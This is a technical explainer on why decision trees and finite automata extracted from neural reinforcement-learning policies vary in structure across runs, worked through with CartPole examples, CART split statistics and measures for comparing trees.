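# Instability of decision trees and automata extracted from neural policies

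## Neural policies, decision trees, automata and extraction

A neural policy is a neural network that receives a description of an agent's situation at each step and returns the agent's next action. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward, can make a policy very good at its task, but nobody can read the resulting weights as a set of rules. Researchers therefore build a smaller model that imitates the network and is easier to inspect, often a decision tree or a finite automaton. Extraction is any procedure that builds such a tree or automaton from the network's outputs or internal states. The network is called the teacher policy, and the tree or automaton that one run of the procedure returns is called the extracted model.

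Repeating the same extraction procedure with a new data sample, a different random seed or a slightly different setting can produce a model that takes nearly the same actions but has a different structure. A tree may have different tests near the top or different thresholds, and an automaton may have more or fewer states. This instability is a problem because people extract models in order to read their structure.

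### Policies and memory

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write a policy as a function $\pi: S \to A$ from states to actions. In CartPole, a standard control exercise, the policy has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. The pole is attached to the cart by a hinge. The *Cart Pole* documentation for Gymnasium, a public library of such tasks, lists four state variables (cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity) and two actions (push left or push right, with a fixed force). A CartPole policy is therefore any rule that assigns a push to every combination of the four variables. Each episode starts with all four variables at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than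 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

Those four numbers and the push determine what happens next, so a policy that observes all four gains nothing from past observations. When some of the numbers are hidden, past observations can help. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tasks with incomplete observations, includes a version of CartPole that hides the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the agent has to add up velocities over time to recover them. Other benchmarks hide the velocities instead, and *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) uses control tasks of both kinds. When the velocities are hidden, a single observation of a nearly upright pole doesn't show whether it is swinging left or right. The two cases require opposite pushes, and only earlier observations can distinguish them.

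A recurrent policy supplies the missing memory through a hidden state, a vector of continuous numbers that the network carries from step to step. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes how the network turns the observation $o_t$ into features $f_t$, computes an action $a_t = \pi(h_t)$ from the hidden state $h_t$, and updates that state by $h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$. Automata are the usual target when the teacher is recurrent because they also carry a state from step to step, which a decision tree over the current observation does not.

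### How a tree and a machine pick an action

A decision tree repeatedly splits the input space, each time by comparing one feature with a threshold. The tree below has three test nodes and four leaves. Its thresholds are illustrative. Angles are in radians, and negative values mean left.

```
angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
├─ yes: pole angle ≤ 0.04 ?
│       ├─ yes: push left
│       └─ no:  push right
└─ no:  pole angle ≤ −0.04 ?
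        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  push right
```

A reader finds the action by starting at the top of the tree and following the answers down. A pole at angle 0.02 with angular velocity −0.3 leans slightly right and is swinging left. The answers at the top test and the second test are both yes, so the tree pushes left. Cart position and cart velocity do not affect the choice. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, explain a CartPole tree with four leaves in the same way, one path at a time. For example, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the tree pushes left. Trees are appealing mostly because people can read them this way.

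Automata come from the study of formal languages. The basic kind is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which reads a string and accepts or rejects it. A DFA has finitely many states, and each input symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021) gives the usual formal definition of a DFA as a tuple $\langle \Sigma, q_0, Q, F, \delta \rangle$, where $\Sigma$ is the alphabet, $q_0$ is the initial state, $Q$ is the finite set of states, $F \subseteq Q$ is the set of accepting states, and $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ is the transition function. The definition also allows $\delta$ to omit some transitions, and the DFA rejects any string that needs a missing one. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) gives the example of a DFA that accepts strings repeating "ab"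 any number of times. On the input "ab", it moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$ on "a" and back to $q_0$ on "b", and it accepts the string because $q_0$ is an accepting state.

A DFA outputs only "accept" or "reject", but a policy has to output actions. A Moore machine generalizes the DFA by attaching an output, here an action, to every state. Koul and colleagues define a Moore machine as a finite set of states with an initial state, finite sets of observations and actions, a transition function from state and observation to next state, and a policy from states to actions.

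Suppose CartPole reports only whether the pole leans left, leans right or stands within 0.04 radians of upright, and hides everything else. A three-state Moore machine for this version could look like this:

| State | Action | Next state if pole is left | Next state if near upright | Next state if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | push left | A | C | B |
| B | push right | A | A | B |
| C | push right | A | A | B |

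On each observation, the machine moves to the state in the matching column and emits that state's action. The observations left, upright, upright, right take it through states A, C, A and B, and it pushes left, right, left and right. The two upright observations lead to different actions because the machine was in a different state before each one. A pole that leaned left a moment ago and is now near upright is swinging right, so the machine pushes right to slow it. The machine uses its previous state in place of the angular velocity, which the tree could test directly.

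### Extraction and fidelity

Extraction begins with queries to the teacher network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* treats the network as an oracle that can label any input. An ordinary tree learner has a fixed data set, so it runs short of examples toward the bottom of the tree. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates extra inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node, so it can choose even deep tests using as many examples as the experimenter wants. For a policy, the inputs usually come from running an agent in the environment and recording the states it visits.

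To extract a tree, the experimenter records pairs of states and the teacher's actions. An automaton built from the inside of a recurrent network also requires hidden activations. These must be quantised, or mapped from continuous values to a finite set of codes or regions, because a vector of continuous numbers hardly ever repeats exactly. Koul and colleagues run the quantised network and, at every step, log the action and the codes of the previous hidden state, the observation and the new hidden state.

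The next step is to fit the tree or automaton. A tree learner adds one test at a time, choosing the one that best separates the teacher's actions. For an automaton, each distinct code becomes a state, and the logged steps fill a table with one row per state and one column per observation. The table holds only transitions that occurred during the run, so the cell for a rare combination may be empty. Minimisation usually follows, merging states that no future input can distinguish. An automaton can also be learned through queries. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) builds a DFA from the network's outputs and from strings that the network and a draft automaton classify differently. The method assumes no particular internal configuration, so it applies to any recurrent architecture.

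The last step is a check of fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the extracted model and the teacher choose the same action or label. For an extracted model $M$, a teacher $\pi^*$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[M(x_i) = \pi^*(x_i)],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. Craven and Shavlik keep fidelity apart from accuracy, the share of inputs that the tree classifies correctly: a tree that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity and lower accuracy.

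In control, reward takes the place of accuracy, and fidelity can predict it poorly because it counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. When a policy is balancing a pole, a wrong push ends the episode if the pole is about to fall but doesn't reduce the reward if the pole is steady. Bastani and colleagues construct a decision problem in which one policy disagrees with the teacher on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer, yet earns no reward. Another policy disagrees on a share that does not shrink, yet earns almost as much reward as the teacher.

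### Two kinds of stability

Behavioural stability is how far repeated extractions agree in what they output. Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, supplies the formal version. The agreement of two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ is the probability that they give the same output on an input drawn from a distribution $D$,

$$\text{agree}(f_1, f_2) = P_{x \sim D}\,(f_1(x) = f_2(x)),$$

and the stability of a learning procedure is the expected agreement between the models it returns from two separate samples of data. Structural stability is how far repeated extractions agree in their tests, thresholds, states and transitions. Studies of decision trees often call behavioural stability "semantic".

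High fidelity buys a good deal of behavioural stability. If two extracted models each match the teacher on 95% of the same inputs, they can differ from each other on at most 10%, since wherever they differ at least one of them departs from the teacher (with two actions, exactly one). No such bound exists for structure. Here is a second CartPole tree:

```
pole angle ≤ −0.04 ?
├─ yes: push left
└─ no:  pole angle ≤ 0.04 ?
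        ├─ no:  push right
        └─ yes: angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
                ├─ yes: push left
                └─ no:  push right
```

It chooses the same push as the earlier tree in every state. Left of −0.04 both push left, right of 0.04 both push right, and in between both choose by the direction of swing. Their agreement is therefore 1 under any distribution, and both have three tests and four leaves. But their top tests differ, and no leaf in one tree is reached through the same set of tests as a leaf in the other. A reader of the earlier tree would report that the policy depends first on which way the pole is swinging, while a reader of this one would report that the swing matters only when the pole is nearly upright. Both reports describe the same function correctly, but an engineer would be wrong to take the priority of swing in the first report as a fact about the teacher.

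The Moore machine above can also vary in structure without changing its behavior. States B and C emit the same action and have identical successors, so a machine with the two merged would always choose the same pushes. One extraction run might return a machine with three states and another a machine with two.

Dwyer and Holte state in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* that structural stability is sufficient but not necessary for semantic stability. Structural stability guarantees semantic stability only if "same structure" includes the thresholds and the actions at the leaves. If a comparison allows small differences in thresholds, as theirs can, two trees may count as structurally the same and still disagree on inputs between the two thresholds.

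Whether structural instability matters is disputed. Turney argues that differences in the mere expression of a concept should not concern anyone, and therefore prefers agreement. This is reasonable for prediction, but it fits less well with a case he reports himself, in which process engineers used trees to find the causes of low yield in a factory. The engineers lost confidence when different batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees, even after a demonstration that the trees predicted accurately. Turney's remedy is to choose $D$ carefully, because two trees may test different features that almost always move together in the training data, and then only inputs that break the correlation will expose the difference. He recommends a uniform distribution over all inputs. The drawback for a policy is that many such inputs are states the cart would never reach. The two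 CartPole trees would also agree under any choice of $D$.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term Rashomon Effect for the common situation in which many different models in a class have about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is below a threshold, typically slightly above the loss of a reference model. In extraction, the natural loss is disagreement with the teacher, and the two CartPole trees belong to the same Rashomon set for any teacher.

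### Four sources of variation

Four inputs determine which member of the set a given run returns. The extracted model is $M = E(\pi^*, D, \lambda, r)$, where $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $D$ is the distribution of states that supplies the data, $\lambda$ is the settings of the procedure, and $r$ is the extraction seed, the random number that fixes sampling, initialisation and tie-breaking in one run. Each input can change while the others stay fixed.

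Changing only $r$ gives the variation due to the sample and the extraction seed. CartPole's random starting states already make every batch of episodes different. Some procedures also draw a random subsample before fitting the tree, and those that train an auxiliary network to quantise hidden states start from random weights. The variation from sampling should shrink as the sample grows, but the variation from initialisation or tie-breaking may not.

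A person chooses the settings $\lambda$, often with no strong reason to prefer one value over its neighbour. Vos and Verwer cap their trees at 16 leaves in one comparison. Craven and Shavlik cap theirs at 15 internal nodes and consider at least 1,000 examples before each split. Koul and colleagues have to pick the number of units in the layer that quantises the hidden state, and try 4 and 8 in their synthetic tasks. An experimenter who repeats a run with new seeds but the same settings will not see the variation that comes from these choices.

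The distribution of visited states, $D$, depends on which policy is acting. A teacher that balances well keeps the pole within a few degrees of upright, so data from its own episodes contain few states with a steep lean, and a tree fitted to them can choose almost any action in those states without lowering its measured fidelity. An imperfect tree will drift into those states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that methods such as DAgger (dataset aggregation) and its descendant VIPER address this by running the current extracted policy, adding the states it visits to the data with the teacher's labels, and fitting again. This repairs the coverage but also creates a feedback loop, because the tree from one round shapes the data for the next. A small difference in an early sample can therefore alter $D$ itself, and drawing more data from each resulting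 distribution does not remove the difference between them.

Retraining replaces the teacher $\pi^*$ with a network that may earn the same reward through different actions in many states, in which case a faithful extraction ought to return a different model. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes retraining from different initialisations as the most common way to approximate a Rashomon set, so the multiplicity here is among the teachers, before any tree is extracted. Experiments do not always separate variation between teachers from variation due to the extraction seed. When Vos and Verwer compare trees of different sizes, they train a new teacher network for every random seed of VIPER. This is sensible for judging a whole pipeline, but the spread across their seeds mixes changes in the teacher with changes in the extraction, so it does not show how much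 two trees from one fixed teacher would differ.

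## Why near-tied splits make trees change

A tree learner can return a different tree for each new sample, even when the teacher, the settings and the distribution of states are all fixed. At every node, it keeps the test with the best score and discards the others, however small the difference. A split is near-tied when two or more tests score almost equally well, and random variation in the sample can then determine which variable appears in the tree.

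### How CART grows a tree

The standard learner is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It puts all the data in one node, the root, and lists every test that could split them. Two thresholds on the same variable give different splits only if some value in the data lies between them. In a sample of 1,000 CartPole states with no repeated values, each of the four variables has 999 distinct splits, so the root has 3,996 candidate tests.

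CART scores each candidate by how well it separates the teacher's actions, usually with Gini impurity. For a node in which a share $p_a$ of the states carry action $a$, the impurity is

$$I = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2.$$

This is the probability that two random draws from the node, with replacement, carry different actions. It is 0 when all the states carry the same action, and with two actions it peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. A test that sends $n_L$ of the node's $n$ states to the left child and $n_R$ to the right leaves an impurity of

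$$I_{\text{after}} = \frac{n_L}{n} I_L + \frac{n_R}{n} I_R,$$

and CART chooses the test for which this is lowest. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, a study of trees that imitate a fixed teacher, call the same quantity the Gini gain, although lower values are better.

Suppose the teacher pushed left in 500 of 1,000 recorded CartPole states and right in the other 500, so the root's impurity is 0.5. Three of the candidates might score as follows (the counts are illustrative):

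| Test at the root | Yes branch | No branch | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| angular velocity ≤ 0 | 380 left, 120 right | 120 left, 380 right | 0.365 |
| cart velocity ≤ 0 | 125 left, 375 right | 375 left, 125 right | 0.375 |
| cart position ≤ 0 | 260 left, 240 right | 240 left, 260 right | 0.499 |

CART picks angular velocity, which leads cart velocity by only ten states. Splitting on angular velocity puts 760 of the 1,000 states on a side where most states share their action, compared with 750 for cart velocity.

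The learner then divides the data and repeats the search in each child node, using only the states that reached it. It stops splitting a node that holds too few states, has no test that lowers the impurity enough, or is at the experimenter's depth limit. Some versions prune the finished tree, which removes branches but doesn't change the remaining tests. The search is greedy because it scores each test only by the immediate drop in impurity and never reconsiders a test it has chosen.

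The learning algorithm chooses each split using only the states that reach that node, so a different root changes the data used for every later split. A push to the right accelerates the cart rightward and swings the pole leftward, so cart velocity and angular velocity tend to have opposite signs. Suppose the top two tests in the table send 910 of the states to corresponding sides and the other 90 to opposite sides. If cart velocity takes the root, each child keeps 455 of the 500 states it would have had under angular velocity and swaps the other 45. Most later candidates' scores change a little, but the score of "angular velocity ≤ 0" changes a lot. Under the angular-velocity root, that test is useless because every state in a child gives the same answer. Under the cart-velocity root, it can still separate the 45 states in each child on which the two tests differ, and it may well become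 the second test.

Changing a split's threshold has the same kind of effect, even when the variable stays the same. Dannegger (1997), in *Tree stability diagnostics and some remedies against instability*, points out that the threshold determines which cases go to which child, so moving it alters every partition below that split.

### Breiman's account of unstable procedures

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. The definition is heuristic, and he argues mostly from linear regression. He lists CART, neural networks and subset selection (regression that keeps only a few of the variables) as unstable. Nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression, which keeps all the variables but shrinks their coefficients, are stable.

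Comparing subset selection with ridge regression shows the mechanism in a simple case. With uncorrelated, suitably scaled variables, both methods start from the same least-squares estimate $b$ of a coefficient. Subset selection keeps $b$ if $|b| \geq \lambda$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge divides $b$ by $1 + \lambda$. If $\lambda = 1$ in both and a slightly different sample moves $b$ from 0.99 to 1.01, the ridge coefficient goes from 0.495 to 0.505, while the subset-selection coefficient jumps from 0 to 1.01.

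When a few states change, the impurity scores CART uses to compare tests change only slightly. But the tree records only the test with the best score, so when two tests are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can replace one variable with another.

To reduce prediction error, Breiman perturbed the data many times, fitted a predictor to each version and averaged the results. Bagging does this with resampled data sets, and Breiman says its success depends on instability, meaning that small changes in the data produce large changes in the predictor. Averaging doesn't help someone who wants to read a policy, because nobody can follow the average of fifty trees from top to bottom as they could a single tree. Breiman concedes that stabilised predictors lack simplicity, and he leaves open whether there is a more stable version of CART that returns a single tree.

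### The probability that two samples disagree

How often a near-tie flips depends on the gap between the two tests, the noise in that gap, and the number of states in the sample. Suppose test 1 leaves less impurity than test 2 over the full distribution of states, with a true gap of $g > 0$. The learner computes an estimate $\hat g$ of this gap from $n$ sampled states.

Each estimated impurity is a smooth function of a few proportions, such as the share of sampled states that go to the left child and carry the action "push left". A proportion is an average over states, so by the central limit theorem its sampling error is approximately normal when $n$ is large. The delta method, which replaces a smooth function with its linear approximation near the true values, extends this to the impurity scores and to their difference. Zhou and colleagues use these two steps to show that, approximately,

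$$\hat g \sim N\!\left(g, \frac{s^2}{n}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of one state's contribution to the gap. The learner picks the worse test whenever $\hat g$ is negative, which happens with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Two independent samples disagree when exactly one of them picks the worse test, so the probability of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$.

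For $g = 0.005$ and $s = 0.3$, again as an illustration, the formula gives:

| States in each sample | One sample picks the worse test | Two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 9% |
| 100,000 | less than one in ten million | negligible |

These values of $g$ and $s$ fit the CartPole example. Suppose that, over the full distribution, the angular-velocity test places 75.25% of states correctly, meaning on the side where most states share their action, and the cart-velocity test places 74.75% correctly. Suppose also that the two tests send 9% of states to opposite sides. Only that 9% affects the comparison, because the tests are both right or both wrong on the rest. A sample of 1,000 contains about 90 such states, of which the angular-velocity test places 47.5 correctly on average and the cart-velocity test 42.5. The expected lead for angular velocity is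 5 states, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so cart velocity leads in roughly three samples out of ten. With 10,000 states, the expected lead is 50 and the standard deviation only 30.

$p$ depends on the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide needs four times as many states for the same reliability. When $g = 0$ and $s$ is positive, $p$ is one half and two samples disagree 50% of the time, however large $n$ is. If two variables always produce the same partition of the data, $s$ is also zero, their scores are identical in every sample, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines the split. A rule that always takes the first column will return the same tree on every run, but this apparent stability reflects the order of the columns.

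In practice nobody knows $g$. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that a rerun would choose differently from the observed gap, using twice the variance because both runs contain sampling noise:

$$P(\text{rerun picks the other test}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat g|\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With $s = 0.3$, an observed gap of 0.005 in 10,000 states gives a 12% chance that a rerun picks the alternative test. When a node has many candidate tests, the procedure adds up these probabilities for all the alternatives to the current best test. The sum is an upper bound on the chance that a rerun picks any of them, and the procedure uses it to determine whether to sample more states before splitting.

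### Correlated variables

The CartPole example also explains why correlated variables produce near-ties. Let $d$ be the share of states that two tests send to opposite sides, and let $\delta$ be the net share of those states that favours the better test. In the example $d$ is 0.09 and $\delta$ is 5 out of 90, or about 0.056. As long as the two actions are equally common, both tests split the data in half and the tests are close in quality, the ratio in the flip formula is approximately

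$$\frac{g}{s} \approx \delta\sqrt{d}.$$

The more closely two variables move together, the smaller $d$ becomes. If $d$ falls from 9% to 1% while $\delta$ stays the same, the disagreement at 10,000 states rises from 9% to 41%, because the tests now differ on only about 100 of those states. State variables in control tasks are often correlated because a single action changes several of them at once.

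Neighbouring thresholds on one variable are an extreme case of near-ties. Moving a threshold past one data point moves only one state to the other side of the split, so the best threshold nearly always has neighbours that score almost as well, and its exact value will rarely repeat. This is often harmless because these thresholds lie within a narrow range, but Dannegger shows a case where they do not. He grew trees to predict relapse in breast cancer patients and plotted the split score against the threshold. The plot for the number of affected lymph nodes had one dominant peak, at 6.5. At a node lower in the tree, the plot for PAI, a protein measured in the tumour tissue, had two separate peaks. When he resampled the patients at that node and searched for the best threshold each time, the confidence interval for the threshold covered both peaks.

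Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often the choice of features changes. They trained one random forest (a model that combines many trees), kept it fixed as the teacher, and extracted a tree of depth 3 in each of 100 runs. The runs differed only in the random seed that generated 1,000 synthetic inputs. Two trees counted as having the same structure if they tested the same features in the same positions, whatever the thresholds. One data set described breast tumours by features that include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which all measure size. On this data set, the most common structure appeared in 11 runs, the next two in five runs each, and the fourth in three. No other structure appeared more than three times, so the 100 runs must have produced at least 30 structures.

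Their second data set, on mammograms, has yes-or-no features and gave fewer structures. Four of them accounted for 91 runs:

| Root test | Age band tested in one bottom node | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| irregular shape | 30 to 45 | 44 |
| irregular shape | 45 to 60 | 20 |
| circumscribed margin | 30 to 45 | 18 |
| circumscribed margin | 45 to 60 | 9 |

Two near-ties explain all four, one at the root and one between age bands at the bottom. The bottom split used the younger band about equally often under either root, in 69% of the trees with irregular shape at the root and 67% of the others.

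The root tie does not affect how the trees divide patients. Trees with irregular shape at the root test circumscribed margin in both children, and trees with circumscribed margin at the root reverse the order. Either order produces the same four groups, and trees with the same age band then split each group by the same third feature. The root feature is therefore as poor a guide to which features most affect the teacher's output here as it was in the two equivalent CartPole trees.

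The instability also appears when the teacher is a neural network instead of a forest. *Approximation trees* (2024), the journal version of the 2018 paper, tests a small network with five units in one hidden layer. Trees built from an ordinary fixed-size sample still varied in structure from run to run, though they were slightly more stable than with a forest because the network gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on this easy task.

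### From one node to a whole tree

Two runs produce the same tree only if they pick the same test at every node. A full tree of depth $k$ has $2^k - 1$ tests, so the number of places where the runs can differ roughly doubles with each extra level. Suppose, for illustration, that the runs pick the same test at each node with probability 0.9, independently of the other nodes. They then agree on all 7 tests of a depth-3 tree with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, and on all 31 tests of a depth-5 tree with probability $0.9^{31} \approx 0.04$.

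Treating nodes as independent is a simplification, since a changed root makes changes further down much more likely. This matters less than it seems for the probability that the whole tree repeats, because that calculation uses only the chance that each node repeats given that the nodes above it did. Once two runs agree on a split, the two child nodes split separate sets of states, so their sampling errors are nearly independent.

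Assuming a constant repeat probability of 0.9 is a more serious problem, because lower nodes have less data. If every node has the earlier gap of 0.005 and standard deviation of 0.3, and the root has 10,000 states, the root split repeats with probability 0.91. Its two children receive about 5,000 states each, and their splits repeat with probability 0.79. The four nodes below them receive about 2,500 each, and their splits repeat with probability 0.68. The whole depth-3 tree repeats only 12% of the time. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids the shortage of data at lower nodes by generating new examples at each node, but its candidate splits can still be nearly tied.

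The number of possible tree structures also grows very rapidly with the permitted depth. Zhou, Xu and Hooker analyse the choice between complete trees in the same way as the choice between tests, replacing $g/s$ with the mean difference in loss divided by its standard deviation. Because there are more candidates at greater depth, they assume that the smallest of these ratios, the one for the two most similar trees, shrinks as depth grows. They show that the sample needed to separate the candidates can then exceed what a computer can handle, and they advise keeping the tree shallow.

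A tree's fidelity does not measure how stable its structure is. In a simulation by Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, trees agreed with a fixed forest on about 95% of new inputs on average, and this agreement barely changed as the cap on sampled points per node rose from 10,000 to a million. However, the number of distinct structures in 100 runs fell to one only at the highest cap. Some nodes in that tree needed about a million points to settle on a test, even though the data came from an almost tree-shaped rule with five variables.

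### Globally optimal trees

Some near-ties exist only because CART scores each split without considering the splits that could follow it. Dannegger simulated an outcome that depended on a Boolean combination of two variables and added three noise variables. Neither relevant variable separates the classes well alone, so no first split scores clearly better than the rest. Across resampled data sets, the root split used each relevant variable about equally often, and in some samples it used a noise variable. A learner that compared complete trees would measure how well the relevant variables separate the classes together, and would gain little by splitting on noise first.

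Optimal tree methods make this comparison by searching for the tree with the lowest total error within a size limit. They often use mixed-integer optimisation, in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) takes up Breiman's question about a more stable single tree. It reports that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones, especially when combined with feature selection, but still unstable. It attributes the remaining instability to the Rashomon effect, since a slight change in the data can move the optimum from one member of the Rashomon set to another. The optimal learner still picks one tree from a discrete set, so the flip formula applies to it, with $g$ as the gap in total error between two trees.

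Global search can even create ties that greedy search would have resolved. The mammogram trees that test shape and margin in opposite orders divide patients identically, so with the same predictions at the leaves they have the same total error on any data. CART can still separate them because it scores the root test alone, and with enough data it will always choose the feature with the lower impurity. An optimal learner that scores only finished trees scores them equally. The two CartPole trees that choose the same push in every state also tie if the experimenter limits the number of leaves, since both have four. A depth limit of two would break this tie by excluding the second tree, which needs three tests on its longest path, but that choice would have nothing to do with the teacher.

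## How to measure whether two extracted models differ

The two CartPole trees that choose the same push in every state are identical by one measure and have nothing in common by another. Anyone who calls an extraction procedure unstable therefore has to say which measure they used. The main ways to compare trees are by their predictions, the input regions their leaves cover, summary properties such as size and depth, the arrangement of their tests, or their complete paths from root to leaf. Automata also allow an exact comparison of structure, because all automata that accept the same strings have the same smallest form.

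### Agreement of predictions

Agreement compares only the outputs of two models, so it works for any pair, even a tree and an automaton. Turney estimates it by running both models on $n$ random inputs and computing the fraction of outputs that match. The standard error of this estimate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 inputs.

The stability of a whole procedure is harder to estimate because it is an average over pairs of extractions. Turney splits the data in half at random, trains one model on each half, measures their agreement, and repeats this $m$ times. The standard error can be as large as $0.5/\sqrt{m}$ no matter how many inputs he tests per pair, since the two models might agree on every input in some pairs and on none in others. For ten pairs, that is 16 percentage points.

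Agreement varies much less across pairs of faithful extractions. If every extracted model has 95% fidelity on the same inputs, the agreement between any two is between 90% and 100%. The standard deviation across pairs is then at most 5 percentage points, and the standard error for ten independent pairs is at most 1.6 points. These bounds don't include the sampling error within each pair.

Like fidelity, agreement gives every disagreement equal weight.

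### Regions, size and arrangement

Region stability, which Dwyer and Holte introduced, also uses random inputs but has a stricter condition for a match. Two trees match on an input only if it lands in equivalent leaves, which predict the same class and have the same set of tests, in any order, on the path from the root. Redundant tests don't count, so a path with A ≤ 3 and A ≤ 1 is equivalent to one with A ≤ 1 alone. Two older structural measures gave the lowest possible score to any two trees with different roots, even if the trees were otherwise nearly the same.

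Dwyer and Holte illustrate region stability with two trees that classify lymph-node disease, one learned from 106 examples and the other from the same 106 plus one more. The extra example nearly doubled the number of tests, and only one path occurs in both trees. If 5 of 100 random examples reach the leaf at the end of that path, region stability is 0.05.

Because exact thresholds rarely recur, Dwyer and Holte treat two thresholds as equal if they lie within a chosen percentage of the variable's range. They try tolerances of 0, 5 and 10%. The score can depend heavily on the tolerance. Suppose a variable $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two trees push left below a threshold and right above it. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6, region stability is 0 with a tolerance of 5% and 0.9 with a tolerance of 10%. One extra test also makes two regions count as completely different, even if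 they are otherwise similar, and the two equivalent CartPole trees score 0.

Size and depth are easy to compute but capture little of a model's content. The two CartPole trees are the same size, though one is a level deeper. Variable importance is more informative, but it can differ between trees that compute the same function. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and an output that is 1 only if both inputs are 1. One tree tests $x_1$ first and tests $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is 1, while the other tree reverses the order. In each tree, Gini importance, which credits each variable with the drop in impurity at its splits, is twice as high for the variable tested second.

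Other measures compare the arrangement of the tests. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. Turney objects that such measures tend to be ad hoc, apply to only one kind of model, and treat logically equivalent models as different. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) review several simpler measures in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*. One ignores the thresholds and counts the positions at which two trees test different variables, sometimes with a penalty that depends on depth. Another compares only the sets of variables the trees use, so any two trees that use all four CartPole variables are at distance zero.

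### The path-matching distance

Bertsimas and Digalakis compare whole paths. They describe each path by the range of values it allows for every variable and the output at its leaf. For numerical variables, the distance between paths $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[k^p \neq k^q].$$

Here $u_j^p$ and $l_j^p$ are the upper and lower limits that path $p$ sets on variable $j$, $u_j$ and $l_j$ are the limits of the variable itself, $k^p$ is the action at the leaf, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for different actions. Categorical variables add a similar term for the categories that each path allows. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest $\lambda = 2D$ for trees of depth $D$.

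To compare two trees, they pair up the paths in the way that gives the smallest total distance. When the trees have equally many paths, every path gets a partner. Otherwise, every path in the smaller tree gets a partner, and each path left over in the larger tree adds its weight,

$$w(p) = \sum_{j \text{ restricted by } p} \frac{u_j^p - l_j^p}{u_j - l_j}.$$

A computer can find the best pairing quickly, since the task reduces to a linear optimisation problem.

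For example, a one-split tree might push left if $x_1 \leq 0.5$ and right otherwise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0 to 1. Its left path covers $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 and any value of $x_2$. Moving the threshold to 0.6 changes one limit on each path by 0.1, which adds $0.1/2 = 0.05$ per path to the measured difference, or 0.1 in total.

If the split uses $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ and the threshold stays at 0.5, the upper limit of $x_1$ on the left path rises from 0.5 to 1 and the upper limit of $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0.5. Each change adds 0.25, so the left path contributes 0.5. The right path contributes the same, and the total is 1.0.

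Changing the variable therefore produces ten times the path distance that changing the threshold does. But suppose that $x_1$ is spread evenly over the visited states and $x_2$ always lies within 0.02 of it. The trees that test different variables can then disagree only when $x_1$ is within 0.02 of 0.5, which happens in 4% of visited states, while the trees with different thresholds disagree in 10%.

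The table compares the original tree with both variants and with a tree that keeps the test but swaps the two actions:

| Change to the tree | Path distance | Agreement on visited states | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| threshold 0.5 becomes 0.6 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| $x_1$ becomes $x_2$ | 1.0 | at least 96% | 50% |
| left and right trade places | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Swapping the actions reverses every decision, yet it produces no larger a path distance than replacing the variable. With $\lambda = 2$, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches the two paths that end in "left" with each other and the two that end in "right" with each other, even though the paths in each pair cover opposite halves of the range. A study of instability therefore needs to measure agreement as well as path distance.

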